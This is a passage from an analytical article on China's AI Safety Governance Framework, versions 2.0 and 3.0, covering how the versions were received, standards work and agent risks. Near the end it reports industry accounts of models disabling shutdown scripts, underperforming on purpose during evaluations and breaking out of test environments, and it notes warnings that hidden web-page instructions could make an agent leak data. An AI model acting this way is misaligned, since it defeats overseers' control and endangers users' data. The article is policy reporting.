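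The calls for international cooperation are harder to explain as domestic policy. Framework 2.0 proposes that countries share information about emerging AI threats and develop global rules through the UN and other multilateral bodies. Geopolitechs describes the change from version 1.0 to 2.0 as partly a move "from a domestic focus to an international presence", although version 1.0 already named the same multilateral bodies. The state press also stressed international cooperation, and the headline of Lin's article put "Global Collaboration" ahead of "Risk Management".

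### The commentaries by Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun

Hong Yanqing, the cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, argues that version 2.0 brings China's measures into line with international practice. Hong's main example, in a commentary that Jiang quotes, is the labelling and tracing of AI-generated content, which Hong compares to American and European approaches to synthetic media. Hong also cites the recommendation to use deepfake detection tools when governments publish information or courts collect evidence. According to Hong, these measures show China's "openness and willingness to cooperate in global AI governance".

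Hong's examples show that Chinese measures resemble foreign ones, but a regulator can borrow an idea from abroad without writing for a foreign audience. Sheehan and Singer also use labelling to support the domestic reading, because China has put its own labelling standards into effect.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called version 2.0 a "major leap" because its core objective had moved from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control. Wang also argued that the new category of derivative risks goes beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" to include social structures, scientific work and humanity's long-term survival. Wang described the ultimate aim as protecting national security, social stability and the continuity of humankind, listing the two largely domestic concerns first.

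The CAC published Wang's commentary on its own website, so it was presumably comfortable with this emphasis, but that does not make the commentary official policy. Sheehan and Singer consider explainers like Hong's an imperfect guide to future regulation but a useful guide to how influential scholars understand the text. Geopolitechs writes that much of the academic debate on AI governance in general seems to have had little influence on policymaking.

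### Evidence for the domestic reading

Sheehan and Singer's first argument is that the framework came out during China Cybersecurity Week, which they call "a thoroughly domestic event", a week before the UN General Assembly meetings in New York. China instead used the UN meetings to launch the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, which they describe as a relatively vague call for other countries to follow China's approach to spreading AI throughout the economy.

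Chinese diplomats had opportunities to promote the framework at the UN. On 24 September 2025, Vice Minister of Foreign Affairs Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that AI should always remain under human control and that major powers should cooperate to keep terrorists from misusing it. Framework 2.0 covers both subjects. The next day, Ma promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China had proposed in July, and said it could complement the UN's new AI initiatives. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with an office in Beijing, does not mention the framework in its account of Ma's speeches.

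The venue is limited evidence that the framework was meant mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 had released version 1.0 at the same annual campaign, so it may have been keeping to its schedule in 2025. Still, a government that wanted mainly to reach foreigners would probably have chosen a different event for the two releases.

Sheehan and Singer's second argument is that the framework has a record of leading to domestic standards. They conclude that version 2.0 is mainly a domestic roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy to develop standards and other regulatory tools. They also see a secondary, international role, in which China leads by example and offers other countries a detailed "Chinese approach" to AI risks. In their view, it does not prepare for any specific international agreement.

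Geopolitechs reaches a similar view by looking at the CAC's position. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the regulator became more cautious and did not rush to issue new binding ones. The yearly framework updates, published through TC260, let it keep its influence. Geopolitechs expected the CAC to concentrate on the domestic system while the proposed world organisation represented China and its allies abroad. If this reading is right, the framework lets the CAC guide companies without committing to binding rules for a technology that keeps changing.

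The legislature's next step, on 28 October 2025, was consistent with this caution. It revised China's Cybersecurity Law for the first time and added an article on AI. The article commits the government to improving ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and safety oversight, but Concordia AI found that it creates no new binding obligations for AI developers.

Although the framework has a domestic purpose, the government may not take every risk in it equally seriously. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* cited version 2.0 as one sign that AI safety had risen "much higher on the agenda" in Beijing, but thought the government had not yet made up its mind about the subject.

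### Standards work after versions 1.0 and 2.0

If the framework is a plan for domestic standards, new standards should follow from it. In January 2025, four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft of its AI Safety Standards System for comment. The draft covers 24 current and future standards, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). TC260 had already approved or begun work on those concerning the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It also planned standards on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment and AI agents. To address loss of control, it proposed a guide to building guardrails, which limit what an AI system can do. Version 1.0 had offered few measures against that risk, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on the guide.

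Some Chinese specialists had read version 1.0 the same way. Researchers at the China Electronics Standardization Institute stressed in the journal China Information Security that standards were needed to implement the framework. The institute had an interest in this reading, since it works on standards and has housed TC260's secretariat.

By October 2025, some of the standards in the plan, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content, had taken effect. Sheehan and Singer present this as an early sign that the framework was being turned into standards. However, the plan included work already under way, so the labelling standards might well have gone ahead without the framework.

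Risk grading is a better test, because the five risk levels and the factors for assigning them were new in version 2.0. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading, whose title SESEC gives as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The committee moved so quickly that it had probably planned the standard before releasing the framework. This is the strongest evidence for the domestic reading, because TC260 had begun turning one of the main additions in version 2.0 into something Chinese companies and regulators could use.

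TC260 had published a practice guide on AI emergencies even sooner, on 22 September. The guide covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, with four levels of severity for incidents. It includes instructions for companies on how to prepare for incidents and when to notify regulators. The committee must have started on it before version 2.0 came out, so it is better evidence of TC260's domestic priorities than of the framework's influence.

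The grading standard has moved more slowly since then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 included the classification and grading of AI applications in its priorities for the year, published on 4 April 2026. That is the latest public sign of progress, and no finished standard has been reported as of late 2026. The wait is not unusually long, since China's generative AI standard took fourteen months even though its drafters started from a much more detailed text. Still, the grading standard does not yet support Sheehan and Singer's prediction that China would turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States.

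On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced a more permanent body for this kind of work, an AI Safety Working Group. It took over the subject from a group that also dealt with fields such as quantum computing. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai laboratory where Wang works, and one of the vice-chairs is Zhang Zhen of CNCERT/CC. The group's tasks include proposing a structured system of AI safety standards. When Concordia AI reported on the group that spring, TC260 had not yet updated its January 2025 plan to reflect version 2.0.

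At the new group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for exploring how countries could recognise one another's AI test results. Such recognition would help Chinese developers sell abroad, and the proposal shows how technical standards can serve both domestic regulation and foreign policy.

### Version 3.0

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, Shandong province, at the opening ceremony of China Cybersecurity Week. In the preface, TC260 wrote that it had kept the earlier versions' "core logic" of classifying risks, responding with technical measures and adding broader governance. The CAC's notice, carried by Xinhua, describes this continuity in the same words.

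TC260 kept much of what was new in version 2.0, including the principle on loss of control, the appendix on trustworthy AI, the three risk categories, the factors for grading risks and the arrangement of the safety guidelines by stage.

The main addition is a third appendix, the "Agentic AI risk management framework". It takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for risk grading and two for trustworthy AI. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar whose CCTV interview appears in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), attributes the change to what AI systems can now do. An agent's actions in virtual space can directly affect the real world, which creates risks that a system limited to answering questions does not.

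In the main text, TC260 divides the risks of agents into four groups. An agent may have more access than it should, or an attacker may steal its credentials. It may misunderstand its user's intention or drift from its goal while planning. The tools it calls may be compromised. Its memory may be corrupted or stolen, leading to bad decisions or leaks of sensitive data.

TC260 also treats some forms of uncontrolled behaviour as present problems. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, performed worse on purpose when they detected an evaluation, or broke out of a test environment into real external systems. It lists such behaviour among AI's inherent risks. Version 2.0 had warned that AI might escape human control in the future.

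Chinese regulators had already spent months dealing with AI agents when version 3.0 came out, which helps to explain its attention to them. The agent OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and several agencies issued warnings about it. In March, CNCERT/CC warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and that it could misread what its users wanted. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring and removing it safely.

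Officials who explained version 3.0 also talked mostly about domestic work. CCTV News interviewed people from the two organisations that the CAC had named as taking part in the drafting. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said China still needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators do spot checks. Li also mentioned help for developing countries and called China's approach a practical reference for other countries.

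The framework still had diplomatic content. TC260 kept its complaint about unilateral coercive measures, which it attributed to "certain countries". It also called for study of shared criteria for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

The clearest link to current diplomacy is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which TC260 names in its principle on open cooperation. The committee calls on countries to make full use of this and other "authoritative, open platforms" and to coordinate their AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards more closely. Xi Jinping listed the same three areas when he promoted the organisation at the APEC summit in autumn 2025. It was then still a proposal with few public details, but in 2026 TC260 treats it as a platform that countries can already use.

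Xi's language also overlaps with the framework's. In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", according to DigiChina's *Forum*. TC260 uses the same Chinese words, 内生 and 衍生, for its inherent and derivative categories. Xi may have taken them from the framework, or both may have drawn on wording already common in Chinese policy. DigiChina calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the same sense as AI safety researchers abroad.

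Some foreign coverage of version 3.0 linked it to US-China relations. On 23 September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published a brief titled "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump", which also covered AI talks between the two countries. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) described China as "quietly releasing" the framework and contrasted the release with Beijing's cool response to a proposal by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei to slow the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. The release was quiet only from a foreign point of view, since TC260 presented the document at the opening ceremony of a national campaign and Xinhua reported it that evening.
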